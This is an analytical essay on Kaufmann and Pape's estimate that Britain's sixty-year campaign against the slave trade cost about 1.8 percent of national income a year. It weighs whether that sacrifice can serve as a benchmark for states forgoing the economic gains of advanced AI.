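# The cost Britain paid to end the slave trade as a benchmark for forgoing AI's economic gains

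## Britain's campaign against the slave trade and the argument drawn from it

The Atlantic slave trade carried captive Africans to the Americas, where most of them worked on plantations. Britain was its largest carrier when Parliament outlawed British participation in 1807, and for the next sixty years British governments tried to stop other countries' slave trading. In 1999 two political scientists estimated that this effort cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income (a measure close to today's gross domestic product, or GDP) a year, averaged over 1808 to 1867. The estimate has since been used in arguments about moral progress and reparations for slavery. It is also relevant to AI, because if a state once gave up that much for a moral end, perhaps states could also forgo the wealth that many people expect from advanced AI.

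### The campaign, 1807 to 1867

Around 1805 Britain probably had more to lose from abolition than any other country. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape report in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the source of the estimate, that British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805. British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–1806, and both shares were rising. West Indian sugar alone was worth about 4 percent of Great Britain's national income. The planters needed the trade because more slaves died on their estates than were born there. According to the theologian Nigel Biggar in *Britain, Slavery, and Anti-Slavery* (2021), Jamaica imported 575,000 Africans over the eighteenth century but had fewer than 350,000 slaves in 1807.

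Organised campaigning against the trade began in 1787, but abolition bills failed repeatedly during the wars with revolutionary France. In 1806 Parliament closed the trade to colonies that Britain had recently captured. In 1807 it closed the rest of the trade by banning slave imports into the British West Indies, barring British subjects from the business, and shutting British ports to foreign slavers. Slavery itself continued. Planters did not treat their slaves better once they could not replace them, and other nations did not soon follow Britain's example, though abolitionists had hoped for both. A second campaign led to the act of 1833, which promised freedom after a period of forced "apprenticeship" to the former owners and paid those owners £20 million. The Conversation's *Tory MPs' historic family links to slavery raise questions about Britain's position* (2023) puts that sum at 40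 percent of the Treasury's annual income, or about 5 percent of GDP. Another round of petitions forced the government to end apprenticeship early, in August 1838.

Stopping the other slave-trading countries took much longer. By 1826, the United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil had all agreed in principle to give up the trade, but British warships had no general right to search foreign merchant ships in peacetime, and slavers changed flags. Between 1811 and 1850, they still shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic. Britain responded by expanding its patrols off West Africa from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about thirty from 1844. At its height, the West African station took up 13.1 percent of the Royal Navy's manpower, according to Biggar.

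British diplomacy also became more coercive. Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent in 1839, and Brazilian ships in 1845. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and by September Brazil had given in. Cuba, the last large importer, banned slave imports in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 percent of the trade, and independent French and American decisions with the rest. About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, many of them sailors who caught diseases off the African coast.

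### The estimate and its readers

Kaufmann and Pape had in mind the ethnic cleansing and human rights abuses of the 1990s, not technology, and they wanted to know why states so rarely accept serious losses for the sake of foreigners. They defined "costly international moral action" as a foreign policy that a state justifies on moral grounds and that on balance harms the material interests of its own citizens, as many of them know. Disaster relief costs too little to qualify, and so does most development aid. Between 1975 and 1996, the aid that rich countries gave without commercial strings averaged 0.23 percent of their national product. By comparison, Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the British effort cost 1.78 percent of national income a year for sixty years.

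The 1.78 percent figure includes both direct outlay and forgone gain. Direct outlay is money the state spends, for instance on ships, treaties or compensation. Forgone gain, which makes up most of the figure, is income people would have earned had the activity stayed legal. Accounts don't record this income, so it has to be estimated from a view of what would have happened without the policy.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill disputes the view, which goes back to Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), that Britain abolished slavery because it was becoming unprofitable. MacAskill replies that British colonies were producing more sugar than the rest of the world combined in the years before abolition, that retail sugar prices rose by about half when slavery ended, and that the Atlantic slave trade boomed after Britain left it. He also cites the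 cost of the campaign abroad. By his account, "enforcing abolition" took almost 2 percent of Britain's national income each year between 1807 and 1867. He argues that such an effort would have been unnecessary if the trade had been ending anyway.

The number and the dates are fair to the source. Kaufmann and Pape write "nearly 2 percent" in their introduction and date the start of the campaign to 1807, though their cost series starts a year later. But the word "enforcing" is misleading, because enforcement was a small part of the cost and most of the rest was business that Britain stopped doing. This hardly matters for MacAskill's purpose and may even help him, since a country can lose income by leaving a trade only if the trade was profitable. It matters more to anyone who wants to apply the number to AI, where most of the sacrifice would also be income that nobody ever earned. That makes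 the British figure a closer match than it would be if it consisted of naval spending, but also less certain.

Historians have received MacAskill's larger claim with some sympathy. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, holds that almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. He writes that research in the 1970s disproved Williams's claim that the slave economy was in decline, but that Williams's claim about the rise of free-market ideology has lasted better. Logos' essay *What We Owe the Past* is harsher. It calls the understanding of history in MacAskill's book "strangely naive" and uses the book's account of British abolition as its test case.

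In Britain the figure is also used in the debate over the country's imperial record. Biggar reports it accurately, noting that it includes lost business and higher sugar prices. He also cites the historian David Eltis's much narrower estimate that suppression cost British taxpayers at least £250,000 a year for half a century. For comparison, he notes that Britain at the time of his writing spent 0.5 percent of GDP on international aid and just over 2 percent on defence. He wants to show that Britain spent a long time atoning for slavery, and according to Church Times he is especially angry that campaigners for reparations so often leave that effort out. Less careful versions of the claim also circulate. Some put the cost at 2 percent of GDP for fifty years. Others call the West Africa Squadron, the navy's anti-slavery patrol, the most expensive humanitarian intervention in modern history,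 although the squadron accounted for only a small part of the total cost.

### The objection about AI

The AI argument starts from proposals to ban or postpone superintelligence, AI that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Supporters of these proposals fear that superintelligence could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. They acknowledge that a ban would have economic costs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a ban that might last for decades and acknowledges that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

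Many people think the returns from AI are too large for any state to give up. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* bluntly calls a ban "laughable" because investors expect astronomical profits, armed forces expect an edge, and no Western leader will risk falling behind. A more careful version of the argument considers each state's incentives separately. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal study, describes a collective action problem among states that do not want to miss the benefits of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports the critics' similar argument that all states might be better off under a joint moratorium, but each would have a reason to defect. The critics can point to Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

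Both versions rest on the general rule that a policy must serve a state's own interest to be feasible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* does not dispute this rule and argues that a moratorium could satisfy it, because self-interest might lead countries to want one. The British case suggests instead that the rule may be false. On the usual account, Britain adopted a policy that plainly did not serve its own interest and kept it up for two generations.

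Nobody seems to have developed this reply for AI in print. Writers who believe in restraint mostly look to the history of technology instead. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) finds a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that their developers delayed, abandoned or never built, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* does list moral concern among the forces that have limited technology. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* calls for Britain in particular to lead a ban, and cites its record on fertility treatment and arms treaties. The closest comparison to slavery is in Michigan Review's *The AI Takeover, or Lack Thereof*, which says that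 American slavery still made economic sense when "people made it stop". That example concerns a different country, where slavery ended largely through a civil war.

A sceptic can object that most of the technological precedents involved giving up little. Manufacturers gave up the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer once they had substitutes to sell. Masks made poison gas less effective, and a change of wind could blow it back at the side that used it. The British case is attractive as a precedent because the slave trade was lucrative, the sugar islands had no equally profitable substitute for it, and there is an estimate of what leaving it cost.

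### The benchmark argument

Put together from these pieces, the argument has five premises:

1. Britain bore a cost near 2 percent of its national income for sixty years.
2. It did so knowingly, and for a moral reason.
3. The political conditions that made this possible can recur.
4. The economic loss from forgoing advanced AI is comparable.
5. Rivalry between states does not make the two cases different in kind.

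So large returns do not by themselves rule out restraint.

This argument is a reconstruction, and no single author holds all of it. The first two premises come from Kaufmann and Pape, and MacAskill and Biggar both broadly accept them. Kaufmann and Pape are more guarded about the third. They explain British policy by a "saintly logroll", a deal in which a ruling party takes on a moral minority's costly programme to gain legitimacy or votes. They think a single powerful state might one day do something similar without waiting for international agreement, but they say one case cannot show how far their explanation generalises.

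The second premise is in some tension with the third. The more one believes that people chose abolition and were not forced into it by economics, the more the outcome looks like luck. MacAskill quotes the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who called the British antislavery movement "a historical accident". If it was an accident, it shows that such a movement is possible but gives much less reason to expect another.

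The fourth premise has the least support in the literature. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* comes closest to supporting it, noting that when societies have shut down one industry, growth has continued in others. But people dispute whether AI is just one industry among many. In the discussion beneath the essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, one view is that stopping AI would shut off "the source of nearly all growth". The opposing view is that AI frozen at its 2027 level would still push growth comfortably above 5 percent a year, as businesses kept adapting it to robotics and other uses. If that is right, a ban on further progress would cost much less than the total value of AI.

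By Kaufmann and Pape's figures, British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805 but only 15 percent by 1850, while their competitors went on importing slaves. So the British accepted a loss of wealth and power relative to their rivals, as well as a loss in their own total. Losing the sugar market is still not much like losing a war, which a critic of the fifth premise will say is the risk with AI.

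The British case can support a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak conclusion is only that a state can bear a large, lasting loss for a moral end. This refutes the claim that states never do so, and it would hold even if the estimate were far too high, since losing half of 1.78 percent of income a year for sixty years would still be a large sacrifice. The strong conclusion is that the case shows roughly how much loss states will bear, about 2 percent of income a year.

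The strong reading is much more useful than the weak one but much harder to defend. Britain would have paid more than it did. In 1850, with the trade as busy as ever, Parliament voted down a motion to withdraw the African squadron, so 2 percent looks too low as a limit. On the other hand, Kaufmann and Pape picked Britain because it was the most extreme case they could find, so 2 percent looks far too high as a guess about an ordinary state. The British figure might still reassure someone who expects AI to add a percent or two to national income. But forgoing AI that would double national income is a sacrifice on a scale that Britain never faced, and anyone who asks for it can appeal only to the weak reading.

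## What the estimate of 1.8 percent of national income counts

Kaufmann and Pape break their estimate down in a table that lists eight ways Britain lost money. The figures below are theirs, but the sorting by kind is not.

| Source of loss | Percent of national income (yearly average) | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression effort (naval, diplomatic and legal) | 0.05 | Direct outlay |
| Indemnity to planters for emancipation | 0.09 | Direct outlay |
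| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 | Lost revenue |
| Slave trade, with supplies to slave traders | 0.55 | Forgone trade |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 | Forgone trade |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 | Forgone trade |
| Sugar-carrying trade | 0.23 | Forgone trade |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 | Higher prices |
| **Total as printed** | **1.78** | |

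### What each row covers

The suppression row covers the naval squadrons, the diplomacy and the legal costs, and it is surprisingly small. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts more than 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet on anti-slavery patrol at the peak, around 1850, but the navy was only a modest part of the economy. Kaufmann and Pape put the national debt of £800 million at about 225 percent of national product, which implies a national income of about £356 million when Parliament voted the indemnity in 1833. The government spent £48.8 million that year, according to Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan*, or about 14 percent of national income. If the navy took a tenth of government spending, the patrols would have cost about 0.2 percent of national income, and only for the few years of the peak. Eltis's minimum of £250,000 a year for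 half a century comes to just under 0.06 percent of national income when averaged over the sixty years, so the row looks about right. The Spectator, like MacAskill, has used the whole 1.8 percent as the cost of enforcing abolition, which overstates that cost by a factor of about thirty-five.

Kaufmann and Pape's estimate includes the indemnity, the £20 million that Parliament granted to slave owners. It therefore covers the cost of freeing the slaves in Britain's own colonies, although the table's title mentions only suppressing the slave trade.

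They do not explain how they calculated the lost customs revenue. *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* (Absell 2025) reports that in 1846 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Charles Wood, expected duties to raise about £3.5 million a year from colonial sugar, or £4.4 million if Parliament let in foreign sugar on better terms. Parliament did so, but revenue fell.

Most of the total comes from trade. The largest row covers the slave trade and the business of supplying slave traders. British merchants had dominated the sale of goods that traders exchanged for slaves in West Africa, and American, French and Spanish competitors took over the markets that Britain left. The loss of exports to the British West Indies is almost as large. Planters who could no longer buy slaves grew less sugar, at higher cost, and had less to spend on British goods. The loss was serious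 because the colonies were a big market, whose share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 percent in 1803–1807. British ships also had less colonial sugar to carry, which presumably accounts for the 0.23 percent under the carrying trade.

The last row is the extra amount British consumers paid for sugar. Between emancipation in 1834 and the reform of 1846, import duties kept foreign sugar, much of it slave-grown, out of British shops. Absell calculates that the duty on foreign sugar averaged 288 percent of its price, against 72 percent for sugar from the West Indian colonies. Merchants still brought the cheaper foreign sugar into British ports, but resold it to continental Europe. Apprenticeship ended in 1838, and West Indian supply fell by an average of 26 percent between that year and 1850. India and Mauritius made up the shortfall, but British prices still rose to a twenty-year high.

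### A total that does not match its rows

The eight rows add up to 1.95 percent, not 1.78. Rounding cannot explain the difference of 0.17 percentage points, because rounding eight figures to two decimal places changes their sum by at most 0.04. The difference equals the row for reduced exports to West Africa.

Kaufmann and Pape may have left that row out of the sum to avoid double counting. Traders exchanged many of the goods that Britain sold in West Africa for slaves, so the row for the slave trade and its supplies may already include most of the lost exports. The omission could also be a mistake. The article does not explain it, and its wording elsewhere is inconclusive, since "roughly 1.8 percent" fits the printed total but "nearly 2 percent" fits 1.95 better.

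The calculations would presumably clear this up, but they are hard to find. The table's source line reads "Kaufmann and Pape 1999", which is either the article itself or something else from the same year, and the article's references include no other work by the pair. No separate paper with the calculations seems to have appeared since. The references include the standard compilation of British historical statistics, so someone could try to rebuild the trade rows from it, but they would have to guess at the method.

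The larger total is only about a tenth higher than the other, so it makes little difference to the benchmark argument which is right. The missing workings are a bigger problem, because without them readers can't see how the figures in the largest rows were derived.

### Mostly income that Britain never earned

Direct spending comes to 0.14 percent of national income, about 8 percent of the printed total. Lost customs revenue adds 0.08 percent of national income, and higher sugar prices add 0.24 percent. The rest is forgone trade, which comes to 1.32 percent without the West Africa row and 1.49 percent with it. Either way, forgone trade makes up about three quarters of the total.

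This changes how the British effort compares with foreign aid. Rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent, and Norway, the most generous donor, gave about 0.81 percent on the same basis. Both figures count only spending. Britain's spending on its campaign was 0.14 percent, less than the average donor gave and about a sixth of what Norway gave. The campaign cost more than foreign aid only because of the business Britain gave up.

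This is also why the British case resembles giving up AI's returns more than a spending programme would. If the British total had consisted of naval budgets and grants, it would show that a state can raise taxes for a moral cause, not that it can turn down profits.

The comparison is imperfect because much of what Britain gave up was an existing business, with owners, employees and supporters in Parliament, whereas most of the returns expected from advanced AI have yet to arrive. That might make them easier to forgo, although companies have already invested heavily to get them.

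The size of a forgone gain also depends on what would have happened otherwise, and for sugar the plausible answers differ widely. In the thirty-five years after Britain abolished its slave trade, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25 percent, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210 percent. If the British colonies started at 100 units a year, they ended at about 75. The annual loss by the end of the period was therefore about 25 units if production would otherwise have stayed at 100, or about 235 if it would have grown as fast as the competitors' production, to 310. The article does not state which path Kaufmann and Pape assumed. Anyone who estimates the income lost by stopping AI faces a similar choice, with less historical evidence.

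### Checking two rows

The article's text does contain enough numbers to check two of the rows.

The £20 million indemnity was 5.6 percent of one year's national income of £356 million. Dividing by sixty gives 0.094 percent a year, which matches the 0.09 in the table. This suggests that Kaufmann and Pape took each cost as a percentage of income in the year it fell, then averaged those percentages over the period. If they had divided the total cost by the total income of all sixty years, the figure for the indemnity would have been smaller, because the economy was much larger by the 1860s.

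Kaufmann and Pape write that protecting colonial sugar cost consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846, which they count as eleven years. That is 1.4 to 1.5 percent of a national income of £356 million. Averaged over the full sixty-year period, the eleven years of costs come to 0.26 to 0.28 percent of income, slightly more than the 0.24 percent in the table. But income was growing, and if it averaged £400 million over those eleven years, the middle of their range gives 0.24 percent.

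The eleven years of high duties seem to account for the whole row. But Kaufmann and Pape write that Britons paid more for tropical goods before and after those years than they would have if the colonies had kept importing slaves. If so, the row is too low because it omits those extra costs.

The sugar figure may also be too high. Lord George Bentinck, who led the defence of the duties in 1846, told the Commons that the country had sacrificed £24 million in dearer sugar to discourage slavery abroad. He put the saving from slave-grown sugar at a penny a pound and forecast that Britain would consume up to 246,000 tons that year, which implies a saving of about £2.3 million. A little over ten years at that rate gives £24 million, so his figures are consistent, but his total is less than half of Kaufmann and Pape's. Bentinck was arguing that the public would happily pay the extra penny, so he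 probably had more reason to understate the burden than to exaggerate it. Using his £24 million in the same calculation would cut the sugar row from 0.24 to about 0.11 percent and the printed total from 1.78 to about 1.65, so even a large error in the sugar price would leave most of the estimate intact.

### What the sixty-year average hides

The 1.78 percent is an average, and Britain's losses varied considerably from year to year. The £20 million indemnity is the clearest example. Spread over sixty years it was small, but in 1833 it was a shocking sum to a Parliament under pressure to cut taxes. Kaufmann and Pape report that paying it off was expected to need a 4 percent rise in all taxes for ten years. Government spending was about £49 million a year, so the rise would have brought in roughly £2 million a year, enough to cover the indemnity over the decade. The government borrowed the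 money instead, and according to Marginal Revolution it made the final payments on the debt only in 2015.

Consumers bore the cost of high sugar prices directly and over a short period. If national income averaged £400 million between 1835 and 1846, the extra cost of sugar took about 1.3 percent of it each year, more than five times the figure in the table. If trade losses in those years were near their sixty-year average, the total burden was close to 3 percent of income, excluding the indemnity. The burden was much smaller in other years. From 1808 to 1814, for instance, Britain was at war with nearly all the other slave-trading nations and would have attacked their shipping anyway.

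This matters for the strong reading because a government is more likely to abandon a policy in its worst decade than in an average one. Britain kept going through years that probably cost it well over 1.78 percent of national income, so the average understates the loss it was able to bear and makes that loss look steadier than it was.

The estimate means that national income was on average 1.78 percent lower over sixty years than it would otherwise have been. Added together, the losses come to slightly more than one year's national income. Readers used to thinking about AI in terms of economic growth can easily misread the figure as growth that was 1.78 percentage points slower each year, which after sixty years would have left Britain with little more than a third of the income it could have had.

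### The same share of income today

Scaling these costs by the size of the economy is a better way to convert them into modern money than adjusting for inflation, because the benchmark argument is about how much of its income a country will give up. Marginal Revolution scales the £20 million indemnity by the size of the British economy and gets about $170 billion. That is roughly fifty times the inflation-adjusted figure of about £2.4 billion given by Full Fact, because incomes have risen faster than prices since 1833 and the economy as a whole has grown faster still.

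US GDP is now roughly $32 trillion, and 1.78 percent of that is about $570 billion a year. If the costs were divided as Britain's were, only about $45 billion of this would be government spending on enforcement and compensation. Nearly all the rest would be lost business for American companies, lost tax revenue, and higher prices. The same share of world output, which is around $120 trillion, would be about $2.1 trillion a year.

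### Costs outside the table

Kaufmann and Pape count deaths separately from the 1.78 percent. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died, which they considered equivalent to about 55,000 deaths for the United States at the time they wrote. The West Africa Squadron, which operated from 1819 to 1869, had the most deaths.

Other counts are lower. Royal Museums Greenwich gives more than 1,500 naval personnel dead from disease or action, and History Reclaimed gives more than 2,000 casualties, almost all fatal and almost all from tropical disease. Both figures are for the navy, while Kaufmann and Pape also include soldiers garrisoned in Sierra Leone and elsewhere on the coast, members of inland expeditions, and officials of the Sierra Leone court that dealt with captured slave ships. That could explain much of the difference, though they do not give a separate number for each group.

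The table also leaves out the risk of war. Disputes over slavery and the right to search ships led to war scares with the United States and Spain and damaged relations with France.

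## How reliable the estimate is

The first premise of the benchmark argument is that Britain gave up close to 2 percent of its national income for sixty years. Nobody seriously doubts that it paid for the ships and the planters' indemnity, but about three quarters of the total is forgone trade. The size of that part depends on what British merchants and manufacturers would have earned if Parliament had left the slave trade alone.

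### Sixty years of trade that never happened

The row for the slave trade makes sense only if British ships would have kept carrying a large part of the traffic until the 1860s. At their pre-abolition share of 52 percent, they would have shipped about 273,000 people per decade between 1811 and 1850. The rows for West Indian exports and for carrying sugar depend on a similar assumption about the colonies' share of world sugar production, which was 55 percent in 1805.

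Some historians think Britain could have done at least that well. Howard Temperley, in a review that The Victorian Web quotes, wrote that Britain could have dominated the slave trade instead of suppressing it, "and in the process outproduced Cuba and Brazil". The colonies had room to grow. Biggar notes that many former slaves in Jamaica, Trinidad and British Guiana found unsettled land to live on after emancipation. With a steady supply of captives, planters could presumably have grown sugar on some of that land.

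But 1805 is a favorable baseline because Britain's sugar colonies faced unusually little competition that year. A slave revolt had removed Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, from the slave economy. Britain was capturing most of France's other overseas possessions, and it destroyed French and Spanish naval power at Trafalgar that October. Peace would have let competitors back in, and Britain would probably have returned some of the captured islands. Later in the century, European beet sugar took a growing share of the market from cane growers everywhere.

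If Britain had kept importing slaves, it might also have had more revolts to put down. Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, finds that after a large revolt in Jamaica, slave prices and exports fell and the colony spent more on soldiers and police. If Kaufmann and Pape held both British shares steady for sixty years, they probably set them too high.

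### Whether the sugar colonies were already declining

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* that the sugar colonies had been in decline since 1783, well before Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807. If he was right, Britain would have lost much of this trade anyway, and counting the whole loss as a cost of abolition makes the estimate far too high.

Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977), whose title presents abolition as economic suicide. According to Biggar's summary of the book, trade between Britain and the West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The West Indian share of British overseas trade went into long-term decline only well after Parliament had cut off the supply of slaves. Kaufmann and Pape accept this and, in a footnote, dismiss the decline thesis as discredited. Most economic historians would agree with them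 about the years before 1807.

Drescher's evidence shows that the colonies were prospering when Parliament acted, but the estimate depends on how they would have done in 1840 or 1860, and a thriving industry can still decline over the next half-century. Competitors' sugar output more than tripled in the thirty-five years after 1807, so there was clearly demand, and British planters lacked the labour to meet it. It is therefore very unlikely that abolition cost Britain nothing, but Drescher's book can't show how much of that growth British planters would have captured.

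Williams also argued that profits from slavery helped finance the Industrial Revolution, and for decades economic historians rejected this too. David Richardson estimated that slave-trade profits supplied under 1 percent of domestic investment around 1790. Sugar was also smaller than several other industries. Figures by David Eltis and Stanley Engerman, which Daunton (2023) reproduces in a lecture, put West Indian sugar at £5.4 million, cotton textiles at £10.5 million and iron at £14.7 million.

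The idea has regained support since 2022. In *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, Heblich, Redding and Voth used the compensation records to identify slaveholders. Because slaveholding and industry might go together for other reasons, they looked at chance differences in slave wealth caused by weather, which affected how many captives died on the Atlantic crossing. They found that the extra wealth moved people from farming into manufacturing and led to more cotton mills and higher property values. Their model implies that slavery wealth raised national income by about a decade's worth of economic growth, and local income by more than 40 percent in the places most involved.

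Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson reach a similar conclusion by a different method in *Slavery, Capitalism and the Industrial Revolution* (2023), tracing the business that slavery brought to other parts of the economy. Writing for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, Niemietz replies in *Imperial Measurement* that every industry has such knock-on effects. Without the slave trade, he writes, "something else would have existed instead", perhaps something more productive, given how heavily the trade relied on the state.

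If national income was growing at 1 percent a year, a decade of growth is about 10 percent of income, more than five times the British estimate. But this is not an alternative estimate of what abolition cost, because Heblich and colleagues study growth before 1835, and the mills that slave wealth had helped to build remained after slavery ended.

The two debates are still connected, because the less the slave economy mattered to Britain, the less Britain can have lost by leaving it. This is awkward for people on both sides. Biggar cites the evidence that slavery contributed little to British industrialisation, and later cites the 1.8 percent to show how much Britain gave up. These claims are in tension, though they don't strictly contradict each other, since a trade can bring in a good deal of income without paying for any factories. Critics of the empire who think slavery made Britain rich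 have the opposite problem, because their view implies a larger sacrifice.

### Lost sales and lost income

Niemietz's remark about "something else" also applies to the trade rows, and it weakens the estimate more than the decline thesis does. Exports are turnover, so a country that loses £1 million of exports does not usually lose £1 million of income.

A fall in exports can overstate the loss of national income. Suppose a Manchester firm sells £100 of cloth a year in Jamaica. It spends £40 on imported cotton, and the other £60 is income for its workers, suppliers and owners in Britain. If the Jamaican market closes and the same workers and machines produce £50 of British income by making cloth for Germany, Britain loses £100 of exports to Jamaica but only £10 of income. The same reasoning must apply to the real figures. Kaufmann and Pape call two of their rows "reduced exports", but don't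 state whether they subtracted anything for imported materials or for new business elsewhere.

At least one large West Indian fortune did move into other investments. John Gladstone, the father of the future prime minister, had £336,000 invested in the West Indies in 1833 and only £1,200 in shares. Ten years later he had £52,850 in the West Indies and £213,150 in shares, mostly in railways. Over the same decade his total fortune rose from £636,200 to £690,300, according to the figures Daunton reproduces. Gladstone is an imperfect example because he received part of the indemnity, so taxpayers helped him to move his money. His fortune also grew by less than 9 percent in those ten years, after growing by 27 percent in the previous five.

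Shipping could adjust as well. The sugar from India and Mauritius that replaced West Indian supplies had to travel much further. British ships presumably carried a good deal of it, which would offset some of the 0.23 percent that Kaufmann and Pape attribute to the lost carrying trade.

Eltis's work allows a rough check on the largest row, the 0.55 percent for the slave trade and its supplies. He found that Britain spent almost as much on suppressing the trade between 1816 and 1862 as it had earned in profits from it over the forty-seven years to 1807. He put the spending at £250,000 a year or more. Annual profits of about that size would be 0.55 percent of a national income of about £45 million, but Britain's was several times larger. The row should exceed profits because it also covers the business of supplying the traders, and because the trade might have grown after 1807. Even so, the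 gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the row is turnover, or income that people could have earned in other ways.

Nobody has measured how much of the lost trade was a real loss, so the table below is only an illustration. It includes the full 0.46 percent from the non-trade rows and varies how much of the 1.32 percent for trade is counted. All figures are percentages of national income per year.

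| Share of the trade rows that was a real loss | Trade | Other rows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.32 | 0.46 | 1.78 |
| Half | 0.66 | 0.46 | 1.12 |
| A fifth | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The printed total seems to omit the West Africa row. Adding it back raises the top figure to 1.95, but the figure for a fifth to only 0.76.

There are reasons not to set the figure too low. Workers who lost their jobs in a depression, such as that of 1829–31, may have found no other work for a long time. Some assets had no good second use, and merchants had presumably chosen these trades because they paid better than the alternatives. But sixty years is a long time, and British industry was expanding quickly. A Sheffield cutler who lost African orders in 1808 might have had a hard year or two, but it's hard to believe the cutlery trade was still short of that income in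 1850, so a fifth seems closer to the truth than the whole.

This affects the claim that the British campaign was the most expensive moral effort on record. Norway's untied aid, at about 0.81 percent of national product, comes closest in Kaufmann and Pape's comparison. Britain's yearly cost exceeds Norway's only if more than about a quarter of the total in the trade rows was real loss. That is quite possible but no longer obvious.

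The same distinction affects any comparison with AI. AI companies' revenue is a gross figure, like the lost exports. A properly made forecast of how much AI will add to GDP is a net figure, because it already allows for what the same people and capital would otherwise have produced. The full 1.78 percent is probably closer to gross, so it is not directly comparable with such a forecast.

### Payments from some Britons to others

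Much of the £20 million indemnity stayed in Britain. Leon-Ablan counts more than 25,000 slave owners. Besides the planters, they included London bankers and merchants who had taken over slaves from defaulting estates, and people in Britain who had inherited a few slaves or an annuity. A payment from British taxpayers to British owners does not by itself make the country poorer. On this view, most of the 0.09 percent should be subtracted from the total.

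Simply removing the indemnity from the estimate ignores what the owners gave up in return. In 1825 the Anti-Slavery Society reckoned that compensation might have to reach about £33.6 million, so the £20 million that owners received may have been well short of their losses. They lost the unpaid labour of the people they had owned, and the indemnity only decided how much of that loss taxpayers would share. Kaufmann and Pape describe the planters as mostly absentee landlords living in England, yet their table has no row for the plantations' own profits. An estimate that excludes the indemnity as a transfer should therefore add something for those profits. A transfer is also a sacrifice for the people who pay it, which matters if the question is what voters and taxpayers will accept.

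Two other rows have the same problem. Some of the extra money consumers paid for sugar went to planters in Britain, and some went to wages for plantation workers who had previously been unpaid. Part of the customs revenue the government lost may have stayed with the people who would otherwise have paid it.

Because of the Napoleonic Wars, Britain would have attacked most foreign slavers from 1808 to 1814 anyway. If the losses were spread evenly, leaving out the losses from those seven years would cut the average for the full period from 1.78 to about 1.57 percent. That correction is too large, because the war doesn't explain why British merchants gave up slaving. They might have done very well in those years if they had continued, since so many of their competitors had been driven from the sea.

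The estimate also leaves out the enslaved. Kaufmann and Pape set out to measure the cost to "British metropolitan society", meaning people in Britain, so their figure includes neither the suffering of the slaves nor the value of their freedom. This can make a gain look like a loss. When former slaves left the plantations to farm for themselves, they produced less sugar for export and British merchants lost business, but the former slaves had chosen to leave. The 1833 act began freeing more than 800,000 people, and accounts that included them would almost certainly show a gain from abolition. Leaving them out is reasonable when the question is how much Britain gave up, but it means that 1.78 percent is not the net cost of abolition to everyone it affected.

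### Rival figures for money, ships and deaths

Direct spending should be much easier to establish because governments record it, but published figures differ by a factor of about three. Eltis's minimum of £250,000 a year comes to £12.5 million over half a century. Sullivan's *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade* puts the cost of the West Africa Squadron at almost £40 million over about sixty years. Sullivan's figure would be just under 0.2 percent of national income a year, using the 1833 level of income, compared with the 0.05 percent that Kaufmann and Pape allow for all suppression.

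Most estimates of the navy's commitment at its peak are closer together, ranging from about 13 percent of its men to a sixth of its ships and marines. The higher figure comes from The National Archives' sales page for Sullivan's book, *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*. The outlier is an article in The Conversation by the historian Mary Wills, which puts the cost of the patrols at "half of all naval spending" and at 1 to 2 percent of government expenditure.

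Those two figures are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that the entire navy took only 2 to 4 percent of government spending, far too little for the largest navy in the world. It is also unlikely that about an eighth of the navy's men used half its money. *The Royal Navy and the suppression of the Atlantic slave trade* (Wills, 2012) describes a squadron made up mostly of the navy's smallest warships, with crews of 60 to 135, so its share of the budget was probably smaller than its share of the ships.

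The figure of 1 to 2 percent of government expenditure is believable on its own. Government spending was about £50 million a year, so the figure implies £500,000 to £1 million a year for roughly thirty ships, or about £17,000 to £33,000 per ship. Multiplying the yearly cost per ship by the number of ships in each year gives an estimate for the whole campaign. Wills counts six ships in 1818 and 27 by 1848, and Kaufmann and Pape give about fifteen for 1835–1843. Biggar reports that the number seldom fell below twenty until 1865, and Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, gives twenty to thirty for the whole period from 1831.

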